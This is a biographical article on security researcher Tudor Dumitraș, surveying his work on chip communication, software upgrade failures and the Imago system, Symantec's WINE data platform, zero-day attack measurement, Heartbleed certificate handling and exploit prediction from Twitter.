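# Tudor Dumitraș: career and research from Carnegie Mellon and Symantec to the University of Maryland

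## Education and doctoral research on software upgrades at Carnegie Mellon

Tudor Dumitraș is a computer security researcher and a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland. He wrote his master's thesis in 2003 and his doctoral thesis in 2010, both at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He then worked at Symantec Research Labs, where he built WINE, a platform that gave outside researchers access to data from real computers. He joined Maryland in 2013, and the university later promoted him to associate professor with tenure (*Khaligh, Dumitras, and Papamanthou Receive Academic Promotions*) and to full professor from 1 July 2026 (*Babadi, Dachman-Soled and Dumitras Receive Academic Promotions*). In *Research*, a summary of his projects, Dumitraș writes that his overall goal is to understand why computer systems fail or behave unpredictably, stay unavailable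 for long periods, and fall victim to attacks. He studied failures and unavailability as a student and began working on attacks later.

Five terms recur in his security research. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not, and an exploit is code or input that takes advantage of one. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes, such as malicious and benign. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it.

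### Education and early work on fault tolerance

Dumitraș earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Politehnica University of Bucharest and an engineering diploma in the same subject at the École Polytechnique in France. The University of Maryland's profile *Dumitraș, Tudor* also lists an excellence scholarship from the French government's EIFFEL program for 1999–2001. He earned his master's and doctoral degrees in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon.

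His master's research, with Radu Mărculescu, was on communication inside chips. As components shrink, electrical noise and mismatched clocks corrupt some of the messages between parts of a chip, and it becomes expensive to guarantee that every wire works. Their paper *On-Chip Stochastic Communication* (2003) describes a design that does without this guarantee and lets messages spread like rumors. The chip is a square grid of tiles. A tile with a message offers it to its neighbors, each link passes it on with probability p, and every tile that receives it does the same in the next round. The receiving tile uses a checksum to detect damaged copies and discards them, because another copy will probably arrive by another route.

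Mathematicians had already worked out how fast rumors travel. If n people can all reach one another, and I(t) of them know the rumor after t rounds, then approximately

I(t+1) = n − [n − I(t)] e^(−I(t)/n), with I(0) = 1,

and everyone knows it after about log₂ n + ln n rounds, plus a constant. For a thousand people the two logarithms add up to about 17. On a grid, though, a tile can reach only its neighbors, so the result does not carry over directly, and Dumitraş and Mărculescu left the theory for grids open and relied on simulation. Their simulated MP3 encoder kept working with up to 70% of packets corrupted or 80% of packets lost to full buffers. They had no realistic data on how such chips fail, so they tried the whole range of failure rates instead. The duplicate messages cost energy, and p sets how much: p = 0.5 used half the energy of p = 1.

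Dumitraș then worked with Priya Narasimhan on middleware, software that lets programs on different machines work together. Their system MEAD (Middleware for Embedded Adaptive Dependability) served applications built on CORBA, a standard by which programs call one another across a network. *MEAD* (2005), which they wrote with five colleagues, addresses a conflict between real-time operation, which requires knowing a system's timing in advance, and fault tolerance, which must handle failures that occur at unpredictable times. MEAD intercepts an application's requests to the operating system to add replicas and recovery without changing the application.

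MEAD's worst response times were unpredictable. The slowest calls could take a thousand times as long as the average one, and neither the workload nor the configuration settings explained them. In *Adaptive Dependability for Fault-Tolerant Middleware*, Dumitraș reports that these outliers made up only about 1% of remote calls, and that he and Narasimhan found the same pattern in 15 other systems. When they excluded the slowest 1%, they could bound the remaining response times with high statistical confidence. Dumitraș concluded that designers could plan around the 99th percentile instead of trying to predict the maximum.

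### Why upgrades fail

After working on unintended faults in the chip and middleware projects, Dumitraș turned in his thesis to interruptions that administrators schedule. *Improving the Dependability of Distributed Systems Through AIR Software Upgrades* (Dumitraș, 2010) argues that research on fault tolerance had concentrated almost entirely on unexpected faults and security violations, whereas scheduled events such as software upgrades account for most system downtime.

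In *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do about It?* (2009), Dumitraş and Narasimhan describe a costly failed upgrade at AT&T Wireless. In November 2003 the company upgraded a customer-management system tied to 15 older systems. The upgrade disabled several key systems and affected 50,000 customers a week. The company could not go back because it had not preserved enough of the old version. The effects lasted three months and cost $100 million in revenue. Less dramatic failures seem to be routine. In a 2007 survey by Crameri and colleagues, 50 system administrators reported that 8.6% of upgrades fail on average, and some put the rate as high as 50%.

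Companies rarely publish data on such failures. Dumitraş and Narasimhan therefore pooled 55 upgrade faults from three sources: a 2004 study of 21 operators at work on an e-commerce system, a 2006 survey of 51 database administrators, and a set of 2007 bug reports for the Apache web server, which they had analyzed themselves with a colleague, S. Kavulya. They coded each fault by its root cause, its location, the dependency it broke, its label in the original study, and the level of thinking at which the operator slipped (routine action, pattern-matching, or reasoning from first principles). Statistical cluster analysis then grouped the faults that resembled one another, and four types emerged:

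- Simple configuration or procedural errors, such as a typo in a network address or file path.
- Semantic configuration errors, in which the operator misunderstands what a setting does.
- Broken environmental dependencies, as when two programs need different versions of a shared library or try to use the same network port.
- Data-access errors, which cut the system off from its stored data. An operator may, for instance, change the layout of a database (its schema) while the application still expects the old one.

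Of the 55 faults, 47 broke a hidden dependency, meaning a reliance of one component on another that tools cannot detect automatically or that people overlook because the system is so complex. In 56% of cases, the operators broke such a dependency even though they had followed the prescribed procedure correctly. They violated the procedure in 43% of cases, according to the slides of the conference talk, *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (2009). More careful operators would thus have prevented less than half of these faults. The procedures were incomplete because nobody had a full list of the dependencies.

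Dumitraş and Narasimhan left software defects out of their sample, so it cannot show how operator error compares with ordinary bugs. Their claim that broken dependencies are the leading cause of upgrade failure relies on a survey by Crameri and colleagues, who caution that it is not statistically rigorous. Dumitraş and Narasimhan's own estimates of frequency are also imprecise. They put data-access errors at 18.7% of upgrades, with a confidence interval of 0 to 45.1%.

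Dumitraș studied Wikipedia to learn what causes planned downtime. He writes in *Dependable, Online Upgrades in Distributed Systems* that the leading causes there were incompatible schema changes and computationally intensive data conversions. An upgrade could therefore cause unplanned downtime by breaking a dependency, or planned downtime while a site's data was converted. He wanted one mechanism to handle both.

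### Imago and its parallel universe

The usual defense against broken dependencies is to track them, as the package managers in modern operating systems do. But people have to maintain part of the records by hand, and working out a component's dependencies is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Large installations often prefer a rolling upgrade, in which administrators upgrade and restart one machine at a time. Old and new versions then run side by side and must be compatible. In a "big flip", administrators upgrade half of the machines while the other half serves users, and then swap the halves. This avoids mixed versions but leaves only half the capacity available during the upgrade, and both halves still share one database.

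Dumitraș set three requirements for a better method and called them the AIR properties. Atomicity means that users at any moment reach the full functionality of either the old version or the new one, never a mixture. Isolation means that the upgrade does not affect anything the running system depends on, including its performance, its settings and its access to data. Runtime testing means that the new version undergoes tests under real operating conditions. (The 2009 paper has "fidelity" in place of runtime testing: the test environment must reproduce the production environment realistically.)

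Imago, the system he built to meet these requirements, leaves the old installation alone and prepares the new one in a "parallel universe", a separate set of machines, disks and network links. It works in five phases:

1. Bootstrapping: the operators install the new version in the parallel universe, on separate hardware or on virtual machines.
2. Data transfer: Imago copies the stored data across and converts it to the new format on the way. It only ever reads from the old system. A monitor at the old database notes which items users have changed since Imago copied them, and Imago copies those again.
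3. Termination: to catch the last changes, Imago briefly stops new writes to the old system and lets the requests already in progress finish. Users can still read.
4. Testing: Imago saves the state of the new system and runs it on artificial, recorded or live requests, while a comparison program checks its outputs against those of the old version. The old system resumes normal work in the meantime. Afterwards Imago restores the saved state and catches up on any data that changed during the tests.
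5. Switchover: Imago redirects all traffic to the new system at once. Up to this point the operators can cancel the upgrade simply by discarding the parallel universe.

Because Imago changes nothing in the old system, it cannot break that system's dependencies, and nobody has to know them in advance. Its users do need to know where requests enter the system and where the data is stored. The workload must also consist mostly of reads, or the copying might never catch up with the changes. Ordinary e-commerce sites meet these requirements, but peer-to-peer networks do not, and neither do data-processing systems such as MapReduce, which spread their data across many machines.

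### The auction-site experiment

Dumitraş and Narasimhan tested Imago on RUBiS, an open-source auction site modelled on eBay, with 8.5 million data objects, including 5 million bids. The task was to replace the Enterprise Java Beans version with a PHP version. They chose 12 faults from their collection, three of each type, and introduced them by hand during rolling upgrades, big flips and upgrades with Imago. They could not reproduce the effect of one fault, which left 11.

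To measure the damage they used yield:

yield = requests completed / requests issued

If one of the two front-end servers can no longer reach the application behind it, half of all requests fail and the yield is 0.5. A full outage has a yield of 0, and the researchers also gave a score of 0 to latent errors, which do no visible harm until conditions change. They counted a fault as masked if the method made it possible to detect the fault before the affected machine went back into service.

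| Method | Faults masked, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Rolling upgrade | 2 |
| Big flip | 6 |
| Imago | 10 |

The rolling upgrade masked only two faults, both easy to notice because they kept an application server from starting. The big flip caught errors in the half that was offline, but it did not protect the shared database, so it missed all three data-access errors. Imago missed one fault. An operator had given the application servers identical names, so one front-end server used only one of the four, and the light workload hid the mistake. Imago's advantage in yield was statistically significant at the 0.01 level against the rolling upgrade and at the 0.05 level against the big flip.

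Yield can understate the harm. When the researchers renamed the table that held the bids in an auction site's database, only 9% of replies contained errors, but nobody could bid.

The count of masked faults is good evidence that isolation works as intended, but much weaker evidence of how many failures a company would avoid in practice. Imago masked the database faults because it never reconfigures the old database, and those faults came from the same collection that had motivated its design. Dumitraş and Narasimhan warn that the size of the improvement depends on the system and on the faults chosen. They added to the small manual sample 20 typing and structural errors that a program generated at random. None of these produced a latent error, which suggests that the kind of mistake Imago cannot catch is uncommon, at least among simple slips.

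Imago's main drawback is the extra hardware it needs, because it duplicates the entire installation for the length of the upgrade. The RUBiS upgrade took about 13 hours, comparable to an offline upgrade, and most of that time was spent copying data. Copying data while users were active raised response times a thousandfold, so the researchers had to make Imago pause whenever traffic picked up. The final halt on writes lasted 39 seconds on average with Apache application servers. Dumitraș proposed renting the extra machines from a cloud provider for the duration of the upgrade, a model he called upgrades-as-a-service.

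### Later evidence on mixed versions

Twelve years later, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied an aspect of upgrade failures that Dumitraş and Narasimhan had left out. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, they examined 123 failures reported for eight widely used systems, including the Cassandra database and the Hadoop file system. They traced 63% to incompatibility between the old and new versions, 33% to clashes between the upgrade and the system's regular operations, 3% to misconfiguration and 2% to broken library dependencies.

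These figures do not refute the earlier study, because the two groups counted different things. Zhang and colleagues excluded failures caused by configuration changes and concentrated on software defects, whereas the 55 faults were operators' errors. It remains unclear which kind of cause is more common overall.

The 2021 results do support part of Imago's design. About 40% of the version incompatibilities involved network messages. These cause trouble only in rolling upgrades, when machines running the old and new versions communicate, so an atomic switchover prevents them. The other 60% involved stored data. In the cluster manager Mesos, for example, the old version saved its state without an ID field that the new version required, and the upgrade crashed every worker machine. Isolation would not prevent such a bug, but a test in a parallel universe could well reveal it while the old system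 was still serving users, especially since 70% of the failures had obvious symptoms such as crashes.

Dumitraș co-organized the first two Workshops on Hot Topics in Software Upgrades (HotSWUp), with Danny Dig and Iulian Neamtiu in Nashville in 2008 and with Neamtiu and Eli Tilevich in Orlando in 2009. Twenty people came to Orlando, some of them from Facebook, Oracle and the engineering firm ABB. The Orlando organizers' *Report on the Second ACM Workshop on Hot Topics in Software Upgrades* summarizes a keynote by David Reiss of Facebook, which upgraded its site every week. During an upgrade, a browser could load a new page from one server and then send a request to another server that still ran the old code and could not process it. Reiss asked the audience for a solution, but the question remained open. In 2010 Dumitraș, Narasimhan and Tilevich analyzed such "mixed-version races", starting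 from errors at Facebook and eBay. They found that if an upgrade moves code from the server to the browser, the code may run twice or not at all, possibly without an error message.

### Graduate honors

Dumitraș won his first research award for the chip work, when *Towards On-chip Fault-tolerant Communication* (Dumitraș, Kerner and Mărculescu, 2003) received the best paper award at the 2003 Asia and South Pacific Design Automation Conference. In 2009 he won the John Vlissides Award for his upgrade research. SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the computing society ACM, established the award for doctoral students who show "significant promise in applied software research". That year he also took first place in the ACM Student Research Competition at OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming, with an entry on online upgrades, and Amazon Web Services gave him a grant to develop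 upgrades-as-a-service. In 2011 Carnegie Mellon's electrical and computer engineering department gave him its A. G. Jordan Award for an outstanding doctoral thesis and service.

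## Symantec Research Labs and the study of attacks on real computers

Dumitraș had little data when he studied failed upgrades. Symantec, the maker of Norton antivirus software, had plenty, because its products sent back reports from millions of customers' computers, but few outsiders could use them. *Symantec's WINE System for Repeatable, Data-Intensive Experiments in Cyber Security* lists Dumitraș as a senior research engineer whose task was to build the Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE). The platform grew out of Symantec's program for sharing field data with universities. Field data are records from computers in ordinary use rather than from laboratory machines or decoys.

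### Private data and unrepeatable results

Researchers have to test malware detectors on malicious files, and around 2011 each group usually kept its own collection. In *Benchmarking Computer Security Using WINE*, Dumitras, Shou and Leita call this common practice and note that the collections differed in size and kind. If two groups reported different detection rates, nobody could tell whether the better result came from a better method or from easier files. Researchers also tended to use a data set for one publication and then forget it.

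Artificial data had not solved the problem. Lincoln Laboratory had produced a shareable test set for intrusion detectors by imitating the statistics of network traffic at several Air Force bases. McHugh objected in 2000 that nobody had shown that the imitation was close enough. The objection matters because a detector's false alarms depend on the harmless traffic around an attack. In the conference talk *More WINE, Less Dahusian Research* (2011), Marc Dacier, who headed a department at Symantec Research Labs, described work done without real data as "Dahusian", meaning intellectually stimulating but of little use against real problems.

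Shou's *Ethical Considerations of Sharing Data for Cybersecurity Research* describes how companies shared some data by hiring students as interns or paying university groups for research, arrangements that reached few people and often ended too soon. Public archives depended on donations, and companies were reluctant to donate data that gave them a competitive advantage. Donors to PREDICT, an archive run by the Department of Homeland Security, could withdraw their data, which made earlier experiments impossible to repeat.

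### How WINE worked

Dumitraș developed the plan for WINE with Darren Shou, a colleague at Symantec Research Labs. *Toward a Standard Benchmark for Computer Security Research* (Dumitras and Shou, 2011) describes five data feeds, which WINE sampled from the larger collections that Symantec used in its daily operations.

| Feed | Source | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reputation | 50 million computers | Program files that consenting users downloaded, with the time, web address and hash |
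| Antivirus telemetry | 130 million computers | Detections of known threats |
| Email spam | 2.5 million decoy accounts | Spam and phishing messages, with statistics from spam filters |
| URL reputation | 10 million domains | Threats on websites that Symantec's crawler visited |
| Malware samples | 200 countries | Viruses, worms and other malicious programs |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes. Antivirus programs recognize threats by signatures, which analysts can write only after someone has found the threat. The binary reputation feed was unusual because it also covered files that nobody had yet judged. Once analysts identified a file as malicious, researchers could look back to see when it had first appeared.

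WINE spread its data over many machines and, where possible, ran each analysis on the machine that already held the relevant records. Indexes on hashes and web addresses let researchers follow the same file or site from one feed to another. The malware stayed in a "red lab" with no network connection so no worm could escape.

A security benchmark has to keep up with new attacks, but repeating an experiment requires the old data. WINE therefore updated its feeds continuously and archived the records that researchers selected for each project as a reference data set. Others could then test competing methods on the same data.

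The data alone would not make an experiment repeatable, so WINE also included a lab book. *Experimental Challenges in Cyber Security* (Dumitraș and Neamtiu, 2011) sets out a procedure in which researchers stated their hypothesis and their input and output data in a proposal, then wrote a script that ran the whole experiment, and documented everything on a wiki. Petros Efstathopoulos, another Symantec researcher, worked with Dumitraș on recording where the data came from. *The Provenance of WINE* (Dumitras and Efstathopoulos, 2012) describes their aim of making experiments "self-documenting". The records included when, where and how Symantec had first seen an attack, and the platform supplied tools for logging each step of the analysis. Researchers still had to write down why they had made each choice, because software could not do this for them.

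Iulian Neamtiu of the University of California, Riverside, who had organized the upgrade workshops with Dumitraș, brought the problem of reconstructing a malicious program's family tree from its files. Malware writers publish no version history against which to check the result. Neamtiu and Dumitraș proposed to train their method on open-source systems whose history is public, including more than 70 versions of Linux from 20 years, and then validate it on malware with WINE, whose records could show when each file had first appeared and where it had spread.

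In the position paper *Ask WINE*, Dumitraș and Efstathopoulos (2012) asked the broader question of whether a decade of new security features in operating systems had made users any safer. They argued that laboratory tests could not answer it and proposed using about 50 million antivirus records from real computers.

### Openness, privacy and the price of access

Shou describes a conflict between the duty to share data so that other researchers can check results and the duty to protect the privacy of the people whose computers supplied it. An internet address in an attack record, for example, may point to someone's infected home computer. American law made sharing harder because three federal statutes restrict the interception or disclosure of communications, and none has an exception for research. The law on health records, by contrast, does provide ways for researchers to obtain data.

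Even with names and addresses removed, others may be able to work out whom a record describes, so Symantec had the researchers work at its laboratories in Culver City, California, or Herndon, Virginia. There they could see the raw records but could not take away a library of malware. *Tudor Dumitras of Symantec* (2011), a blog post about one of his talks, reports that experiments ran on virtual machines in tightly controlled environments.

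Applicants chose data from a catalogue and wrote a proposal, which a board of senior researchers from inside and outside the company evaluated. Shou and Dumitraș's slides, *Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE)*, list the terms. Researchers paid a fee, signed a confidentiality agreement that allowed publication, and accepted all liability for their use of the data. They normally owned their results, but Symantec received copies for internal use.

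Shou concedes that such limits conflict with openness and peer review. WINE let people repeat experiments and check results based on Symantec's data, but only if Symantec admitted them and they could afford the fee and the travel.

### Measuring attacks that nobody had noticed

The best-known study that used WINE concerned zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before it is publicly known. At that stage there is usually no patch for the software and no signature for the attack. Such attacks are also rare, so a decoy computer is unlikely to attract one. Earlier researchers had relied on published exploits or individual incidents, and nobody had measured how long the attacks lasted.

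Dumitraș took up the question with Leyla Bilge, who joined Symantec Research Labs in 2012. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, worked backwards from vulnerabilities that had since become public. One of them, CVE-2010-2568, was a flaw in the way Windows handled shortcut files. The Stuxnet worm, which targeted industrial control systems, exploited it. The method had five steps:

1. Known vulnerability: they collected publicly known vulnerabilities in Windows and Windows software, with their disclosure dates. Each had a CVE number, the standard public identifier. The shortcut flaw became public on 17 July 2010.
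2. Linked signature: they searched Threat Explorer, Symantec's public catalogue of threats, for each CVE number and noted the signatures associated with it. The shortcut flaw had four, including W32.Stuxnet. They discarded generic labels such as "Trojan Horse" by hand.
3. File hashes: they looked up the hash of every file that those signatures had detected, using 225 million detections from 9 million computers.
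4. First appearance: they searched for these hashes in 32 billion download reports, which covered about 300 million files on 11 million computers. The earliest match counted as the start of the attack. For the shortcut flaw it was 13 February 2008.
5. Comparison: if the attack started before disclosure, they counted the vulnerability as a zero-day. Its duration was the disclosure date minus the start date, in this case 885 days.

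They found 18 such vulnerabilities. Using annual security reports, blogs and web searches, they identified seven as known zero-days. The other 11 had apparently gone unrecognized. The attacks lasted from 19 days to about 30 months, with a reported mean of 312 days and median of 8 months. The dates that Bilge and Dumitras list give slightly higher averages, a mean of about 360 days and a median of about 9 months. Both sets of figures support the main finding that attackers commonly had most of a year before the public knew of the flaw.

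Most of the attacks were small, as five of the cases illustrate:

| Software with the flaw | First file seen | Disclosure | Days | Computers reached before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows audio decoder | 26 March 2010 | 14 April 2010 | 19 | 1 |
| Windows Server service | 5 February 2008 | 23 October 2008 | 261 | 450,000 |
| Microsoft Excel | 25 July 2008 | 9 June 2009 | 319 | 20,000 |
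| Ichitaro word processor | 19 March 2009 | 16 June 2011 | 819 | 32 |
| Windows shortcut files | 13 February 2008 | 17 July 2010 | 885 | 1.5 million |

Only three of the 18 vulnerabilities reached more than about a hundred computers. This fits the common belief that attackers save zero-days for selected targets. The timing looked very different in public databases, which had an exploit date for only four of the 18, each within a day of disclosure.

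After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. The size of the increase in attacks is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, which are different measures. They doubted that attackers had merely repackaged old files and thought it more likely that other malware authors had copied a proven exploit.

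The surge is relevant to an old dispute about full disclosure, the policy of publishing vulnerabilities even when no patch exists. Supporters of the policy expect more attacks but hope the pressure will make companies repair their software faster. Bilge and Dumitraș measured the increase in attacks but not the policy's benefit, which would require data on how quickly people install patches. Dumitraș studied patching later, after he moved to Maryland.

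### How far the numbers hold

Bilge and Dumitras describe their durations as lower bounds, since an attack may have begun before anyone in their sample downloaded the file. The download records also go back only to February 2008, and two of the 18 attacks have start dates in that month. The listed dates suggest that this cutoff had a large effect. Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2008 and 2009 had been under attack for about 213 days on average, and those disclosed in 2010 and 2011 for about 544 days. A simple explanation for the increase is that the records covered more time before the later disclosures, although attackers may have become better at hiding.

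The method could also overestimate how long an attack lasted. It assumes that every file a signature detects carries the exploit linked to that signature, but some signatures cover many variants of a worm. If a worm was already circulating when its makers added the exploit, the method would date the start of the attack from an older file that didn't contain the exploit.

With only 18 cases, a few long attacks can shift the mean considerably. Four of the start dates come from files that were each seen on only one computer. All the computers belonged to Symantec customers who had agreed to share data, and people who install antivirus software may be more careful than others. The records show only that a file reached a computer, so they count attacks rather than successful infections.

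The study cannot say how many zero-day attacks took place. On average the method found about two of the zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported each year and missed about eight. Bilge and Dumitras give four reasons:

- Attacks through websites did not appear in the antivirus feed they used.
- Some malware changes its code with every copy, so the hash of a detected file might match nothing in the download records.
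- Many exploits hide in PDF or Word documents, whereas the download records covered only program files. The method missed the 2011 attack on the security company RSA for this reason.
- Some attacks hit so few organizations that even 11 million computers might include none of the victims.

To get around the problem with documents, they looked for programs that an exploit installs after it succeeds. This confirmed two of the 18 vulnerabilities but revealed no new ones. Their first paper also understated the number of zero-days the analysts had found for 2008–2011, giving it as 31. The yearly figures add up to 43, the total that *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) uses. Since 11 of their 18 were new, they suggested that the true number might be more than twice what people had thought. This estimate is plausible, but it depends on the 18 being typical of zero-days in general.

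*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organization RAND Corporation, estimated a much longer average life of 6.9 years for zero-day exploits and their underlying vulnerabilities. It used data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and counted from when a vulnerability researcher privately found the flaw, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack. Bilge and Dumitras counted from when a malicious file reached a customer's computer. More than half of the exploits in the RAND data were still unknown to the public, whereas the Symantec study could include only vulnerabilities that had already become public. The two averages are therefore compatible, because someone could keep a vulnerability secret for six years and then use it in attacks for ten months before the public learned of it.

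### Reception and the fate of WINE

In *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*, Dumitraș lists 15 reports on the study from outlets including *The Economist*, *Forbes* and *Ars Technica*. Several headlines gave the average of ten months, but none gave the median.

The US National Security Agency also gave the zero-day study an honorable mention in its first competition for the best scientific cybersecurity paper, which covered the year to September 2012. NSA (2013) chose Joseph Bonneau's analysis of 70 million passwords as the winner from 44 nominations and gave one other paper an honorable mention. It listed Bilge as Leyla Yumer. On the competition's website, NSA praised the zero-day study's use of data science "to measure a phenomenon that is not directly measurable".

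By the time of the award ceremony in July 2013, Dumitraș was an assistant professor at Maryland, where he continued to work with WINE. He writes in *Data-Driven Security Research* that many of his group's projects use the platform, and the newest work he cites is from 2015. It is unclear when WINE stopped admitting researchers, or whether Symantec ever formally closed it.

Repeating the zero-day study would now be difficult. Bilge and Dumitras archived their data inside WINE, as reference set WINE-2012-003, so rerunning the analysis requires access to the platform. Extending the method to newer attacks would require another way to link vulnerabilities to signatures, because Symantec stopped publishing threat descriptions on 1 January 2020, according to Broadcom, which now hosts Symantec's support pages.

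## Appointment at Maryland and the use of machine learning for defense

Dumitraș joined the University of Maryland's electrical and computer engineering department in 2013. He also holds an appointment in the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS) and belongs to the core faculty of the Maryland Cybersecurity Center. The university granted him tenure effective 1 July 2019, seven years before he became a full professor.

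In *Data-Driven Security Research*, Dumitraș writes that his group bases its defenses on the motives, abilities and limits of real attackers. It does so because the number of flaws in a program is a poor measure of its security, he explained in *Empirical Models for Vulnerabilities and Attacks*, a project summary on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers. Attackers never use some flaws, and old ones stay dangerous wherever users have not installed the patches.

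The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded some of this work. According to the University of Maryland's *Dumitras Receives NSF Award to Study Software Update Vulnerabilities*, the NSF gave him about $175,000 over two years to study how well software updates work, under a program for faculty new to the tenure track. Academic Tree, a database of researchers, dates that grant to 2015–2017 and lists another on how people manage the certificates that secure web traffic, with David Levin, for 2016–2020.

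His honors include a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and first place in the CSAW Applied Research Competition. The University of Maryland lists both in its 2026 promotion notice, without dates or the title of the winning paper. The competition is for security research from the previous year that has practical impact, according to CSAW's *Applied Research Competition*. Dumitraș also chaired the program committee of the RAID security conference in 2022 and helped introduce a prize there for the best practical paper, according to his USENIX biography.

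### Slow repairs and misused certificates

At Maryland, Dumitraș studied how quickly people install patches, a question the zero-day study had left open. He and his colleagues measured patching for 1,593 vulnerabilities in browsers, document readers, media players and similar programs. Dumitraș reports that one computer often contained several copies of the same flaw, for example because two applications included the same faulty library. Users might patch one copy and leave another vulnerable.

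The group used a flaw called Heartbleed to study a repair that administrators had to make largely by hand. Heartbleed became public on 7 April 2014 and affected OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use. An attacker could read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, and that memory sometimes held the site's private key. A site's certificate confirms that the matching public key belongs to the site, so anyone with the private key could impersonate the site. A patch stopped further leaks, but an attacker might already have stolen the key, so administrators also had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate and have the old one revoked.

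In *Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Dumitraș summarizes a study in which he and six colleagues tracked the certificates of the million most popular web domains over six months. Administrators patched most vulnerable servers quickly, but three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and over 87% had not been revoked. Attacks had begun within a day of the disclosure. Some sites obtained a new certificate but kept the old key, which gave no protection against anyone who had already stolen it.

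Revocations rose from an average of 29 a day before Heartbleed to 1,414 a day afterwards, but fell sharply on weekends, a sign that the process depended heavily on staff being at work. Some administrators probably did not understand why revocation mattered. Others had good reason to doubt its value, because the revocation lists grew so long that some became unresponsive, and many browsers accepted a certificate if they could not reach the list.

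Software publishers also use certificates to sign Windows programs, so that users can check where a program came from. Criminals who obtain such a certificate can make malware look legitimate. Dumitraș studied this abuse with two students, Doowon Kim and Bum Jun Kwon. A University of Maryland project page lists their three papers: *Certified Malware* (2017), on breaches of trust in the signing system, *Issued for Abuse* (2018), on the underground trade in certificates, and *The Broken Shield* (2018), on how well revocation works. Kristián Kozák joined them for the last two. After his doctorate, Kim became an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, according to UMIACS's *Graduating Students and Postdocs Affiliated with MC2 Accept Positions in Academia*. At Tennessee he returned to the subject with a study of signed malware in South Korea, which his CV lists.

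### Learning to recognize malware

Dumitraș also used field data to train classifiers. Malware often arrives through a dropper, a small program that downloads others. In *The Dropper Effect* (2015), Kwon, Dumitraș and three colleagues reconstructed the downloads on a computer as a graph, with an arrow from each program to each file it had downloaded. Malicious and harmless downloads formed different patterns. According to Dumitraș, a classifier trained on these patterns detected malware an average of nine days before the antivirus products of the time. In 2017, Kwon and Dumitraș followed this with a method for finding campaigns that silently deliver software, which did not need labelled examples.

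Experts usually choose features, the measurable properties from which a classifier learns, based on their experience and what they have read. Ziyun Zhu and Dumitraș automated the reading with FeatureSmith, a system that mines security papers for features that could help detect malware. Dumitraș lists it among his 2016 publications. Zhu was working at Facebook by 2021.

### Predicting exploits from Twitter

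On 14 October 2014, companies including Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle disclosed 254 vulnerabilities. No security team can deal with so many at once, and attackers exploit only a small fraction of disclosed flaws. The usual guide, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10 and errs on the side of caution. Whatever CVSS score a team chose as a cutoff for predicting exploitation, attackers would exploit fewer than 9% of the flaws above it.

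In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (2015), Carl Sabottke, Octavian Suciu and Dumitraș tried to do better by using Twitter, where researchers discuss technical details and victims describe attacks. From February 2014 to January 2015, they collected every tweet they could that contained "CVE". Their data included 287,717 tweets that gave a CVE number and 5,865 flaws disclosed during that year.

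Their classifier used 67 features: 31 words, 12 statistics about tweets and the people who posted them, 7 components of the CVSS score, and 17 items from vulnerability databases. They chose the words by mutual information, which measures how much a feature X reduces uncertainty about a label Y:

MI(Y, X) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all values of X and both labels, "exploited" and "not exploited". If a word is equally common in both groups, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y) and the score is zero. Of 1,000 candidate words, 38 passed the threshold. The researchers then removed seven by hand because words tied to famous 2014 flaws would soon be useless.

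They took their labels from the descriptions of Symantec's antivirus and intrusion-prevention signatures, and counted a vulnerability as exploited in real attacks if a signature named it. This gave only 77 positive cases, or 1.3% of the total. Symantec had no security product for Linux, so the labels missed attacks there, and a correct prediction of a Linux attack could count as a false alarm.

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points, here in 67 dimensions. Sabottke and colleagues judged it by precision, the share of its warnings that were right, and recall, the share of exploited flaws that it caught:

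precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

They could raise precision only by lowering recall, and they favored precision because the tool was meant to help people set priorities. They plotted recall as a curve and gave no single figure for it. Both measures improved when they kept only Microsoft and Adobe products, which Symantec covered well.

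They also tested the classifier as a live warning system, adding one tweet at a time. At 45% precision, it flagged exploited flaws a median of two days before Symantec's first signature or recorded detection. It flagged Heartbleed three hours after the first tweet, while other researchers first saw attack traffic 21 hours after disclosure. Early warning was impossible in about a fifth of cases because the first tweet came after the signature.

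In *Predicting Vulnerability Exploits With Twitter Analytics*, Dumitraș (2015) describes an order-of-magnitude gain in precision over existing databases, but this holds only at lower recall. At the setting used for early warning, precision is 45%, still about five times what CVSS could achieve.

It is unclear how well the classifier would have worked on future vulnerabilities, because Sabottke and colleagues assigned flaws to the training and test halves at random. The classifier could therefore learn from flaws disclosed after those it was tested on. They acknowledged the problem but had too little data to train on the first part of the year and test on the rest. A later replication of several exploit predictors, *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-Source Data*, found that the choice of training and test data strongly affects the results, and that shortcomings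 shared by the earlier studies had inflated theirs.

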